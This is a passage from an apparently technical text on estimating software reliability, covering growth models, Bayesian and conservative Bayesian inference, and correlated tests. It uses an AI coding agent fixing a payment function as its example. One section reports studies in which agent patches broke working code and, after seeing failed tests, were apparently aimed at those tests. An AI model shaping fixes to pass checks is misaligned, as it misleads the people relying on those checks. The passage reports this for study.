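If the company plans for up to 20 attempts and wants 95% confidence in a pfd below one in 10,000, it needs about 60,000 holdout invoices. It can reuse the same set for every attempt if it tells the agent only that a function failed and stops at the first function that passes. Knowing only that a function failed gives the agent very little help in finding the fault. To show the agent which invoices went wrong, the company has to move them to the working tests and draw a new set of 60,000 for the next attempt. At 50 invoices an hour,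 collecting each new set from live use would take 50 days.

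## Estimating reliability while faults are being fixed

Discarding the results from 60,000 invoices after every correction seems wasteful. If the agent changes one line to fix the dinar fault, the new function is almost the same as the old one, so the old one's record should still be some evidence of the new one's reliability. Reliability growth models use the whole record, including failures, to estimate how reliable a program is now and how reliable it will become as developers fix more faults.

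### Three growth models

A growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate the current failure rate, forecast the time to the next failure and, in some cases, estimate the number of faults left. To collect these times, testers run the program on inputs drawn from its real use until it fails, someone fixes the fault, and testing resumes on fresh inputs. Testers can measure the times in hours of running or by the number of invoices processed. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) reports substantial evidence that execution time works better than calendar time, which includes periods when nobody is using the program.

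The Jelinski-Moranda model, published in 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every fix removes one fault and adds none. While testers wait for failure number i, the failure rate is

$$\lambda_i = \varphi\,(N-i+1).$$

Each fix therefore lowers the rate by the same amount, φ.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 replaces these steps with a smooth curve. The expected number of failures by time t, and the failure rate at that time, are

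$$\mu(t) = a\,(1-e^{-bt}), \qquad \lambda(t) = a\,b\,e^{-bt}.$$

Here a is the expected number of failures if testing continued forever, and b sets how quickly testers find them. This model treats the actual total as random, whereas Jelinski and Moranda treat it as fixed but unknown. Lyu considers the two models indistinguishable for practical purposes.

The Littlewood-Verrall model of 1973 drops the assumptions that all faults are equal and all fixes perfect. It treats each version's failure rate λᵢ as a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter ψ(i), which usually grows with the number of fixes. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, give its two usual forms as β₀ + β₁i and β₀ + β₁i². The average rate, α/ψ(i), falls as ψ(i) grows, and the chance of running for time t without failure is

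$$P(T_i>t) = \left(\frac{\psi(i)}{\psi(i)+t}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With α equal to 1, this has the same form as the earlier result that a thousand hours without failure support an even chance of another thousand. The model also allows for fixes that make the program less reliable. If α is 2 and ψ grows by a tenth after a fix, there is a 46% chance that the new version fails more often than the old one, even though fixes help on average.

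### A fit to 24 failures

Lyu prints a record of 24 failures over 70.7 hours. Most of the early gaps are between one and three and a half hours, and the last three are 5.2, 7.2 and 10.7 hours. To fit the Jelinski-Moranda model, an analyst looks for the N and φ that make the observed gaps t₁ to tₙ most probable. They satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N-i+1} = \varphi\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i, \qquad \varphi = \frac{n}{N\sum t_i-\sum (i-1)\,t_i}.$$

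For these data n is 24, the gaps sum to 70.7, and the weighted sum Σ(i − 1)tᵢ is 1,040. At N = 29 both sides of the first equation are about 1.68, and φ is 24/(29 × 70.7 − 1,040), or 0.0238 failures an hour. The testers have removed 24 faults, so the model estimates that five remain, which gives a current failure rate of 5 × 0.0238 = 0.119 an hour, or one failure every 8.4 hours. The average over the whole record was one every 2.9 hours, so ignoring the fixes would make the program look much less reliable than it now seems to be. The Goel-Okumoto model predicts 32 failures in all and 6.4 hours to the next one, so even two nearly identical models can differ noticeably on a record this short.

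The way to check such a model is to hide the end of the record, make a prediction, and compare it with what happened next. Refitting Jelinski-Moranda after each of the last few failures gives:

| Failures used | Estimated total faults | Predicted mean hours to next failure | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 21 | 46 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 22 | 38 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 23 | 33 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
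| 24 | 29 | 8.4 | not recorded |

All four actual times were longer than the predicted mean. If the predictions were accurate, that would happen about one time in 50. The estimated number of faults, N, fell from 49 to 29 over four failures. An analyst who fitted the model after 15 failures would have found no finite N. Lyu notes that critics have often found estimates like this. They have also found the opposite problem, in which N is barely above the number of faults already removed and the program looks almost perfect.

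Analysts usually check the whole predicted distribution as well as the mean. For each failure, they calculate the probability the model had assigned to a failure by that time. If the predictions are accurate, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.87, so the model was too pessimistic. To compare two models, analysts multiply the probability densities each had assigned to the actual failure times. The model with the larger product has predicted better. Lyu describes running several models on the same record and trusting whichever has predicted best so far. Wagner and Fischer use a simpler test, fitting a model to the first part of a record and comparing the number of failures it predicts by the end with the number that occurred.

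A reliability model's close fit to past failures is weaker evidence for the model than a good record of predictions. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a growth curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM system. The fitted total rises faster and faster throughout those 14 days, but if the curve is extended to day 21, it begins to level off at about day 14.6, just after the data end. The levelling comes from the chosen formula, and the data don't establish that it would happen. Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring how many times the true trend switches between speeding up and slowing down. In 200 simulated histories of one difficult kind, it gave a definite answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

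*deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) raises the more practical objection that managers probably care more about finding faults than about imitating customers, so the test records that analysts fit models to may not reflect real use.

### Why later fixes buy less

Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model to failures found while testing a command and control system. For selected failures, the table shows the total test time up to that failure and the estimated mean time to the next one, in the same units.

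| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini report seeing these diminishing returns consistently in their work.

This happens because some faults cause failures more often than others, and testers tend to find those first. A fault that causes an average of r failures an hour is still undiscovered after t hours with probability e^(−rt). After 1,000 hours of testing, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours has almost certainly been found, while one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours has a 99% chance of still being undiscovered. Later fixes therefore tend to take longer to reach and reduce the failure rate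 by less.

Many faults rarely cause failures. In Adams's data on large IBM systems, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault still matters to a manufacturer with 5,000 machines in use, because it will cause about one failure a year among them. But a single user may be better off without the fix. Suppose the fix has a 1% chance of adding a fault that causes one failure a year. On average, it then adds 0.01 failures a year and removes 0.0002, so it adds 50 times as many failures as it removes.

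### Extrapolating to 23 fixes

Butler and Finelli asked whether reliability growth models could shorten the testing of life-critical software. They used data on a program called A1, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of fault removal. On a logarithmic scale, these probabilities lie close to a straight line on which each fix divides the failure probability by about four.

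The flight-control requirement allows a failure on about three inputs in a million billion. If the line continues that far, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. The last fault would cause a failure on so few inputs that finding it would take 107 trillion tests on average, or about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. For five other programs from the same experiment, the number of faults to remove ranged from nine to 58, and finding the last one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

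Much of this is now a matter of computing power. At a millisecond per test, a million cores could run 107 trillion tests in about 30 hours. The extrapolation is harder to defend, because it extends a line through six points down to a failure probability nearly 300 billion times lower than the lowest one measured. Butler and Finelli assumed a perfect fit only for the sake of argument.

For the payment company, the same line would reach one wrong payment in 4.4 million after ten fixes, and finding the tenth fault would take about 18 minutes on one core. But the company can test the finished function directly with 13 million invoices in under four hours, so it doesn't need a growth model and can restart the count after every fix. A growth model is more useful when tests are slow, for example when the company has to wait for live invoices or pay an accountant to judge each answer.

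### When an agent makes the fixes

Most growth models assume that fixes are perfect, or average out the setbacks to show the long-term trend. This was doubtful even with human programmers. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, wrote that attempts to fix a fault commonly introduce new ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. An agent could change how the function rounds every discount while correcting the rare dinar fault.

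Agents' fixes are usually local, which helps in estimating reliability. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the extra edits added tests, and outside test files the ratio was 1.09. When they undid each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary for passing, slightly less than in the developers' patches. When they tested these unnecessary blocks with further inputs, 89% changed what the program did. The results support fairly well the assumption that a fix leaves most of the program alone, but not that it changes only the faulty behaviour.

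Agents also break code that used to work. *TensorBench* (2026) found that between 16% and 37% of the patches it applied broke at least one existing test, depending on the model. Codex 5.4 broke tests more often than the older Codex 5.3, although it completed more tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a more hopeful result when it compared four agents on bugs that need changes in several places. The agents that repaired the most bugs also reduced regressions the most.

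Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 consecutive change requests from real Python projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later change broke a test that had passed. The failure rate per request was 3% to 6% and did not fall as the chain went on. More work by an agent is therefore not in itself a reason to expect reliability growth. Debugging by agents may still improve a program, since most of the requests were for new behaviour rather than repairs.

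The feedback the company gives its agent also affects the fixes. Cuadron and Gupta tried feedback as sparse as the holdout procedure's, sending only a message that verification had failed and allowing one repair. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, but the share in which some test broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

More detailed feedback has a different risk: the repair may break something else. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) let agents retry repairs of real Python bugs, then ran each project's full test suite on the retries that passed the tests for the bug. Among agents that had seen a record of the earlier failure, 36 of 207 such retries broke other tests, compared with 6 of 121 among agents that had seen only a short lesson or nothing. One explanation in the paper is that seeing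 the failed tests encourages patches aimed at those tests. The new failures came from few tasks, and some of the broken tests checked only formatting or timing.

In the experiments in *TDAD* (2026), by contrast, no patch both resolved its issue and broke an existing test, which suggests that for the model it studied, a patch either worked cleanly or did damage. Because results differ this much, a company has to measure the rate of bad fixes for its own agent and code rather than rely on someone else's benchmark.

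Even a low rate of bad fixes limits what a growth model can support. Suppose that one fix in 20 adds a fault affecting one invoice in 1,000. Immediately after any fix, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at least

$$0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005,$$

or one in 20,000, however good the record was before the fix. This is 220 times the company's target of one wrong payment in ten years. The Littlewood-Verrall model can allow for bad fixes if they keep occurring at about the same rate and size, but a record of a dozen fixes may contain none. The only remedy Littlewood and Strigini see is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Conservative stopping rules can set how long that run should be.

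### Rewrites have no failure record

Agents can also replace a program instead of repairing it. *AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software* (2025) describes a system in which one agent writes code and another tests it. If a test fails, the first agent gets the error and tries to generate the code again. When it produces a new program, the earlier failure times came from code that no longer exists.

Fitting a growth model across such versions would be misleading even if the times between failures got longer. The trend might come from better instructions or a run of lucky attempts, and neither would show that the latest version has fewer faults than the one before. Each version is a new sample of what the agent might write, so the failure record is evidence about the agent rather than about any one version.

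In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique (2026) had agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities and found them typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones under fuzzing. But the new versions failed differently, with fewer memory errors and more hangs, such as infinite loops. A record of the old utilities' crashes would have been little help in predicting when the new ones would hang.

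The payment company can tell a repair from a rewrite without reading the code, by using a standard tool to count the changed lines. If most of the function is new, the company should drop the old failure times. A small count is less informative, because changing one character in a rounding rule can affect every payment.

### What growth models are still good for

A growth model needs a series of times between failures under realistic use, and none of these studies of agents reports one. Huynh's audit, published in November 2026, still relies on simulations and three published failure histories. There is therefore little evidence of how accurately any growth model predicts failures in code that agents maintain.

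The models had a good record for more modest purposes. Littlewood wrote in 1996 that users could usually get accurate estimates from them, and know when to trust them, but only where the required reliability was modest. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes their use at Tandem Computers to help judge whether software was ready to ship. They can also be used to detect when fixing isn't working. If the times between failures stop getting longer, the agent may be adding faults as fast as it removes them, and the company could try another agent or start again.

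The payment company could use a growth model to decide when to begin its final holdout test, which takes 50 days and requires the function to get all 60,000 invoices right. The function would have only a 5% chance of passing with a pfd of one in 20,000, but a 74% chance with a pfd of one in 200,000. The company can let the agent keep fixing faults until the model predicts a pfd near one in 200,000, then stop all changes and run the test. If the prediction is wrong, the company loses 50 days, but its claim about the finished function still rests only on tests of that function.

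## Combining test results with earlier evidence

The 50-day test doesn't account for other things the company may know about the payment function, such as that the task is simple, that similar functions have worked for years, or that the agent usually gets such work right. Bayesian inference is the standard way to add this knowledge to test results. The assessor builds it into the prior, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to produce the posterior, the revised probabilities for each possible failure rate.

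### Updating a failure rate

For software that runs continuously, Littlewood and Strigini describe the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate λ with a gamma distribution:

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{b^a\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}.$$

The assessor chooses the positive numbers a and b, and the average rate is a/b. Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If testers see x failures in t₀ hours, the probability of that result is proportional to λˣe^(−λt₀). Multiplying this by the prior gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t₀ in place of b. The prior therefore acts roughly like an earlier record of a failures in b hours.

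Suppose a is 1 and b is 1,000, so the assessor expects one failure per 1,000 hours. After 4,000 hours without a failure, the expected rate falls to one per 5,000 hours. If the program instead fails once in those 4,000 hours, the expected rate is two per 5,000 hours.

To find the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing, the assessor averages e^(−λt) over the posterior. After a failure-free test, this gives

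$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

In the example, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure rises from 50% before the test to 83% after it. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives t₀/(t₀ + t), the earlier result for an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely.

### When the prior supplies the conclusion

In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a 1,000-hour test raised the assessor's confidence in meeting a million-hour target only from 46% to 50%. This assumes a prior with parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the same test raises confidence from 49.9% to 50%.

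Other choices make the test look much more powerful. If b is 1 and a is about 0.1003, the assessor starts with only a 25% chance of a million hours without failure, and a 1,000-hour test doubles it to 50%. To see where the increase comes from, note that for any prior

$$P(\text{a million more hours}\mid\text{1,000 hours passed})=\frac{P(\text{1,001,000 hours})}{P(\text{1,000 hours})}.$$

With this prior, the assessor expected half of all such programs to fail within 1,000 hours, and half of the survivors to run for another million hours without failing. The test shows that this program is among the survivors, but it provides almost no evidence about how long survivors last, because even a program that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of passing. The assessor assumed the crucial 50% chance of another million hours without failure when choosing a and b.

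Assessors often choose a prior distribution because it looks plausible and makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a complete distribution adds assumptions the assessor never meant to make. These assumptions may do no harm when testers have seen many failures, but the conclusion can depend heavily on them when testers have seen few or none.

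### Searching for the worst prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", instead of choosing a single prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and CBI finds the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives after the tests.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, solve a case simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the payment company is 99% confident that its function's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most one in 2,000, and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts the whole 99% at exactly one in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a function that always fails. The probability that the next payment is wrong is then

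$$0.99\times0.0005+0.01\times1=0.010495,$$

or about one in 95. In general, if the assessor has a doubt of x that the pfd is at most y, the worst case is x + y − xy. This can never be smaller than the doubt itself. To claim one in 1,000 before any testing, the company would have to be 99.91% confident in one in 10,000.

The result improves quickly with testing. A single correct answer rules out a function that always fails, so the 1% in the worst prior must be at a lower pfd. After 50 correct answers, that pfd is about 0.0202. A function with a much higher pfd would almost certainly have failed by now, and one with a much lower pfd would be less likely to fail in future.

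| Possible pfd | Prior probability | Chance of passing 50 tests | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99% | 97.5% | 99.63% |
| 0.0202 | 1% | 36.1% | 0.37% |

The probability of a wrong payment is now 0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.0202, which is 0.000573, or about one in 1,745. After the company's 300 tests, it is 0.000512. But it cannot fall below 0.0005, however many tests the function passes, because the worst prior assigns no probability to values below the company's stated figure.

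Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find that limit too pessimistic. An expert could remove it by stating a second belief, about a much smaller pfd, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. The expert could instead allow some chance that the pfd is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with this, since someone who has seen a simple design carefully checked can reasonably think the developers may have got it completely right.

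An assessor has to find the most pessimistic prior again for each new claim and each new set of results. Before testing, the most pessimistic assumption is that a faulty function always fails. After one correct answer, the same assumption is the most optimistic, because it implies that the function has no faults. An assessor who picks a pessimistic prior at the start and keeps it can therefore end up overconfident.

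### The chance that there are no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, build on this possibility of zero faults by using the probability of fault-freeness, which is the assessor's probability that the artifact contains no fault that could cause a failure. An artifact without such faults never fails, so the chance that an artifact survives any future period, however long, is at least its probability of fault-freeness. For a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life, a 90% chance of no failure requires a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about one in 100,000. A 90% probability of fault-freeness also gives at least a 90% chance of no failure, even if the system faces a million demands.

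Tests are still needed in case the artifact does have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software with a 90% probability of being fault-free. They expect nobody would accept it if the remaining 10% chance of faults could mean a catastrophic failure on one flight in 100.

Let P₀ be the probability of fault-freeness. The worst prior puts the rest of the probability on a single pfd, q. After n correct answers, the chance of getting the next m right is

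$$\frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n}},$$

and CBI reports this for whichever q makes it smallest.

Suppose the company thinks its function has an even chance of being fault-free. A convenient way to complete the prior is to treat every pfd as equally likely if the function has a fault. After 300 correct answers, the company would then be 99.7% sure that the function is fault-free, and equally sure that the next 10,000 payments will all be correct. This prior looks very cautious because it implies that a faulty function would fail half the time on average, but the yen fault has an 86% chance of passing the same 300 tests. CBI gives only a 54% chance that the next 10,000 payments will all be correct. Its worst case is a fault that affects about one invoice in 2,400, which is very close to the yen fault's rate.

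This kind of belief is much more useful when the record is longer. The table shows what the company could claim after its function passes all 60,000 holdout tests, assuming 50 payments an hour around the clock.

| Prior belief | No wrong payment in a year | No wrong payment in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every pfd equally likely | 12% | 1.4% |
| 50% chance of fault-freeness, worst case | 62% | 52% |
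| 90% chance of fault-freeness, worst case | 93% | 91% |

With the first prior, the chance of success keeps falling towards zero as the period gets longer, but with the others it never falls below the original 50% or 90%. Further testing also helps, and 13 million correct answers would raise the 52% in the table to 92%.

One failure removes all of this support. A fault-free function cannot fail, so the probability of fault-freeness drops to zero. Because the company has stated no belief about how bad a faulty function might be, the worst prior allows one that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a product fails after engineers believed it was free of design faults, they normally take it out of service and look for the cause, and they have to build the argument for trusting it again from the start.

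To keep some confidence after a failure, the company has to state in advance how likely the pfd is to lie between two figures above zero, such as one in a million and one in 1,000. If it gives only the upper figure, the worst prior could put the pfd of a good but faulty function so close to zero that a single failure would practically rule that function out, leaving only functions that almost always fail.

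### How long to test after a failure

The company also has to decide how long to test the function after fixing a fault. Littlewood and Wright object to restarting the same test from zero, as many people would, because that treats the corrected function as new and ignores the earlier failure. Even if the fixes had no effect, a function with a pfd of one in 1,000 would pass a 4,602-demand test about one time in 100, so anyone who kept restarting the test would eventually accept it.

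Their stopping rule keeps the whole record. It starts from the uniform prior, in which every pfd is equally likely, and sets a target for future operation, such as a 99% chance of getting the next 46 demands right. After one failure in N demands, the chance of m further correct answers is

$$\frac{N(N+1)}{(N+m)(N+m+1)}.$$

For the 99% target, N must be 9,229 after one failure, compared with 4,602 if there are no failures. If the function fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle the next 8,229 correctly. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, it must handle another 4,627 correctly, which is more than the original test required.

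Littlewood and Wright prefer this target to a bound on the pfd partly because it makes the next test longer after every failure. With a target of 99% confidence in a pfd below one in 1,000, a failure on demand 1,000 would lead to a further test of 5,635 demands, but a failure on demand 4,602 would lead to a further test of only 2,033, less than half the length of the test the function had just failed.

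The rule gives no credit for the fix. Littlewood and Wright defend this because testers don't know how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd, which may have been very little. They also concede that the rule is not cautious enough in assuming that a fix never makes the function worse. This is a serious gap when an agent makes the fixes, because agents' changes often break working code.

### Ten times as many tests

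Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much these figures depend on the uniform prior. They kept only three of its probabilities: a one-in-a-million chance that the pfd is below one in a million, a chance of about one in 10,000 that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and a 99.99% chance that it is above one in 10,000. They then found the worst prior that fits all three. The table shows how many demands, including failed ones, are needed for a 99% chance of getting the next 46 right.

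| Failures so far | Uniform prior | CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The two columns differ because the two priors distribute the 99.99% differently. The uniform prior spreads it evenly, so nearly all of it falls on pfds above one in 1,000, and a few thousand correct answers make those very unlikely. In the failure-free case, the worst prior puts all of it at a pfd of about one in 4,200, just high enough to miss the target. It takes about 47,000 correct answers to make that value sufficiently unlikely. The saving of 42,000 tests comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior, unless the assessor has evidence that high pfds are more common than moderately low ones.

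If the company tests on live invoices at 50 an hour, 4,602 tests take about four days and 46,861 take about 39. All of these figures also assume that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier CBI work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

After a failure, even a small change in the stated beliefs can make the target unreachable. Suppose the company replaces the one in 10,000 in those three facts with one in 4,000. It then no longer specifies how the probability is spread above one in 4,000. After one failure, the worst prior puts all of it there, so no number of correct answers would support the 99% claim.

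The level of detail in the failure record matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is very low. If the record shows only that one failure occurred, further correct decisions can restore that confidence. If the record shows that the failure was a false alarm, no number of correct decisions can restore it, because the assessor might have believed that a good monitor never raises false alarms, in which case the failure proves that this monitor is not good.

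Knowing more leaves the assessor with less confidence because the vaguer record hides the possibility that the failure was of a kind a good monitor never produces. A cautious calculation from the vaguer record can therefore still be too optimistic. The assessor can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum probability for each kind of failure. So the payment company should record whether each wrong payment was too high or too low, and consider in advance whether a good function could make both mistakes.

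### What could justify a prior for unread code

With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor has fewer beliefs to defend but still has to supply them. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts see comparatively few products and rarely learn the true probability of failure on demand of a reliable one. An engineer's feeling that a function is "probably fine" is therefore weak evidence for any particular value.

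For conventional safety software, assessors usually point to careful development and checking. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is evidence about the chance of having no faults, because the methods aim to avoid and remove faults and do not measure how often the remaining ones cause failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, proved free of safety faults in a similar way, that turned out to be so after long use. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby proposed an experiment to test whether assurance standards justify confidence in fault-freeness.

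Most of this evidence is missing for a function that an agent wrote and nobody read. The company knows that the task is simple, but it doesn't know whether the code is. Without a proof or an inspection, it may have only the agent's record, which has to cover similar functions made in the same way. The share of good functions in that record matters a great deal, because for the agent that kept writing functions until one passed 200 tests, the share among its attempts determined whether the accepted function was probably good or probably bad.

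Evidence from an earlier setting can also support a prior, but it is much weaker evidence about the new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failing and now has to drive in summer. Their assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one driving scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone, the assessor is 84% confident that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises that confidence to 90%, and more winter driving adds very little.

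The payment company could use its old invoices in the same way when its mix of suppliers changes, but it would first have to justify believing that the new mix is no harder. Before it expanded into Kuwait, it might easily have been 90% confident of that, and it would have been wrong.

### Is CBI too pessimistic to use?

An assessor with little prior evidence can run thousands of tests and still find that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) supports only a very weak claim, or none. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that deliberate pessimism is a "two-edged sword", since it prevents dangerous mistakes but can make a prediction useless. An engineer might reasonably object that nobody believes the worst prior, such as one that is 99.99% sure the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is exactly one in 4,200.

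Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior describes what the assessor could have believed without contradicting the evidence, not what the assessor does believe. If the final claim is too weak, the assessor has not yet given a reason to exclude that prior. An assessor who has such a reason should add it to the stated beliefs, which will strengthen the claim. Strigini and Povyakalo likewise accept a more specific prior when there are strong reasons for it, and use the worst case to show how much of the predicted reliability depends on that choice.

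The reply is convincing, because CBI is not always more demanding than the uniform prior. If the company could justify a 50% chance of fault-freeness, CBI would need only about 1,270 correct answers for a 99% chance of getting the next 46 right, compared with 4,602 under the uniform prior. The results in Salako and Muhammad's table are pessimistic because their assessor was willing to say so little about low pfds.

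But the reply doesn't help a company that has no earlier evidence. If the company states no prior beliefs, CBI supports no claim, however many tests the function passes. The company can still use the zero-failure bound, which needs no prior but doesn't give the probability that this particular function is good enough. If it can defend even the three weak beliefs in Salako and Muhammad's example, the extra caution adds very little time when tests are fast. At a millisecond each, 46,861 tests take 47 seconds.

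## When tests, versions or reviewers fail together

Those 46,861 tests support the claim only if their results are independent. When tests tend to pass or fail together, a long run without failures can provide little more evidence than a short one. The same problem limits two common ways of adding assurance without reading the code. One is to have several programs vote on each answer, which gives no protection against a mistake they all share. The other is to have several models review one program.

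### Failures in bursts

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe dependence between tests with a model that Klotz published in 1973. A function fails on any given test with probability x, which is its probability of failure on demand (pfd). After a failure, it fails on the next test with probability λ. For the pfd to stay the same from test to test, the chance of a failure after a success has to be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of passing n tests in a row is then

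$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the probability that the next test fails, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). The same pfd then produces fewer bursts, so a run of tests is more likely to miss them all. The table shows this for a function with a pfd of one in 100.

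| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average burst | Chance of passing 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent tests) | 1 test | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2 tests | 22% |
| 90% | 10 tests | 73% |
| 99% | 100 tests | 96% |
| 100% | never ends | 99% |

When bursts average ten tests, the company needs about ten times as many passes to support the same claim. When λ is 1, every result matches the first, so the function's chance of passing every test is 1 − x, or 99% here, even if the company runs three billion tests.

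Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention other causes of bursts besides slowly changing inputs, such as those in a reactor. A first failure can corrupt the software's stored data, or conditions can get steadily harder, as when the weather around an aircraft worsens. The company can prevent most of these causes by starting a fresh copy of the function for each test and drawing the invoices in random order. A λ close to 1 that comes from the tests themselves is harder to rule out.

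### When more clean tests lower confidence

An assessor rarely knows λ but may have doubts about it. Salako and Zhao's example is the protection system of a nuclear plant, which must have a pfd of at most one in 10,000. One of their assessors expects a pfd of one in 10,000 on average and is 63% confident that the system meets the target. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then finds the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. For this assessor, Salako and Zhao's theorem gives:

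| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence peaks at about 22,000 tests, then falls towards zero. A million clean tests could have two explanations. One is that the tests are independent and the system probably has a pfd of about one in a million or less. The assessor originally gave such a low pfd a probability of only about 1%. The other is that the tests are correlated, which the assessor gave a probability of 5%. In the worst case, correlated tests would almost always produce a clean record, even for a system that misses the target. Both explanations fit the results, but the second began five times as likely, so the assessor ends with one chance in six that the system is good enough.

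In practice, the second explanation means the tests were too easy or the oracle was missing failures. Engineers would probably reach the same conclusion without any mathematics if a program they expected to fail once every 10,000 runs completed a million without a failure.

Confidence falls to zero only if the prior gives no probability to a perfect program. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its function is free of faults, a clean record is just as likely under that possibility as under the 5% doubt, so confidence never falls below 0.50/0.55, or 91%, in the long run. Salako and Zhao likewise report preliminary results in which allowing some chance of a fault-free program brings the cautious and ordinary calculations much closer together.

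Past the peak, reducing the doubt is much more useful than running more tests. After 100,000 clean tests, cutting the doubt from 5% to 0.1% raises the nuclear assessor's confidence from 65% to 99%. Running another 900,000 tests instead lowers it to 17%. For the payment company, reducing the doubt means more checks of its oracle and its mix of invoices.

In their later paper, Salako and Zhao find that a clean record can sometimes support less confidence than one with a few failures. In the Klotz model, a single failure among successes proves that λ is below 1, because otherwise no failure could follow a success, and it shows that the tests could catch something. Each further failure still greatly increases the testing needed. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not begin testing, since even good results will eventually lower that confidence.

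The model covers only dependence between one test and the next. It cannot represent a payment function that fails on the last day of every month, or one that an agent updates halfway through the tests.

### Three programs at one in a million

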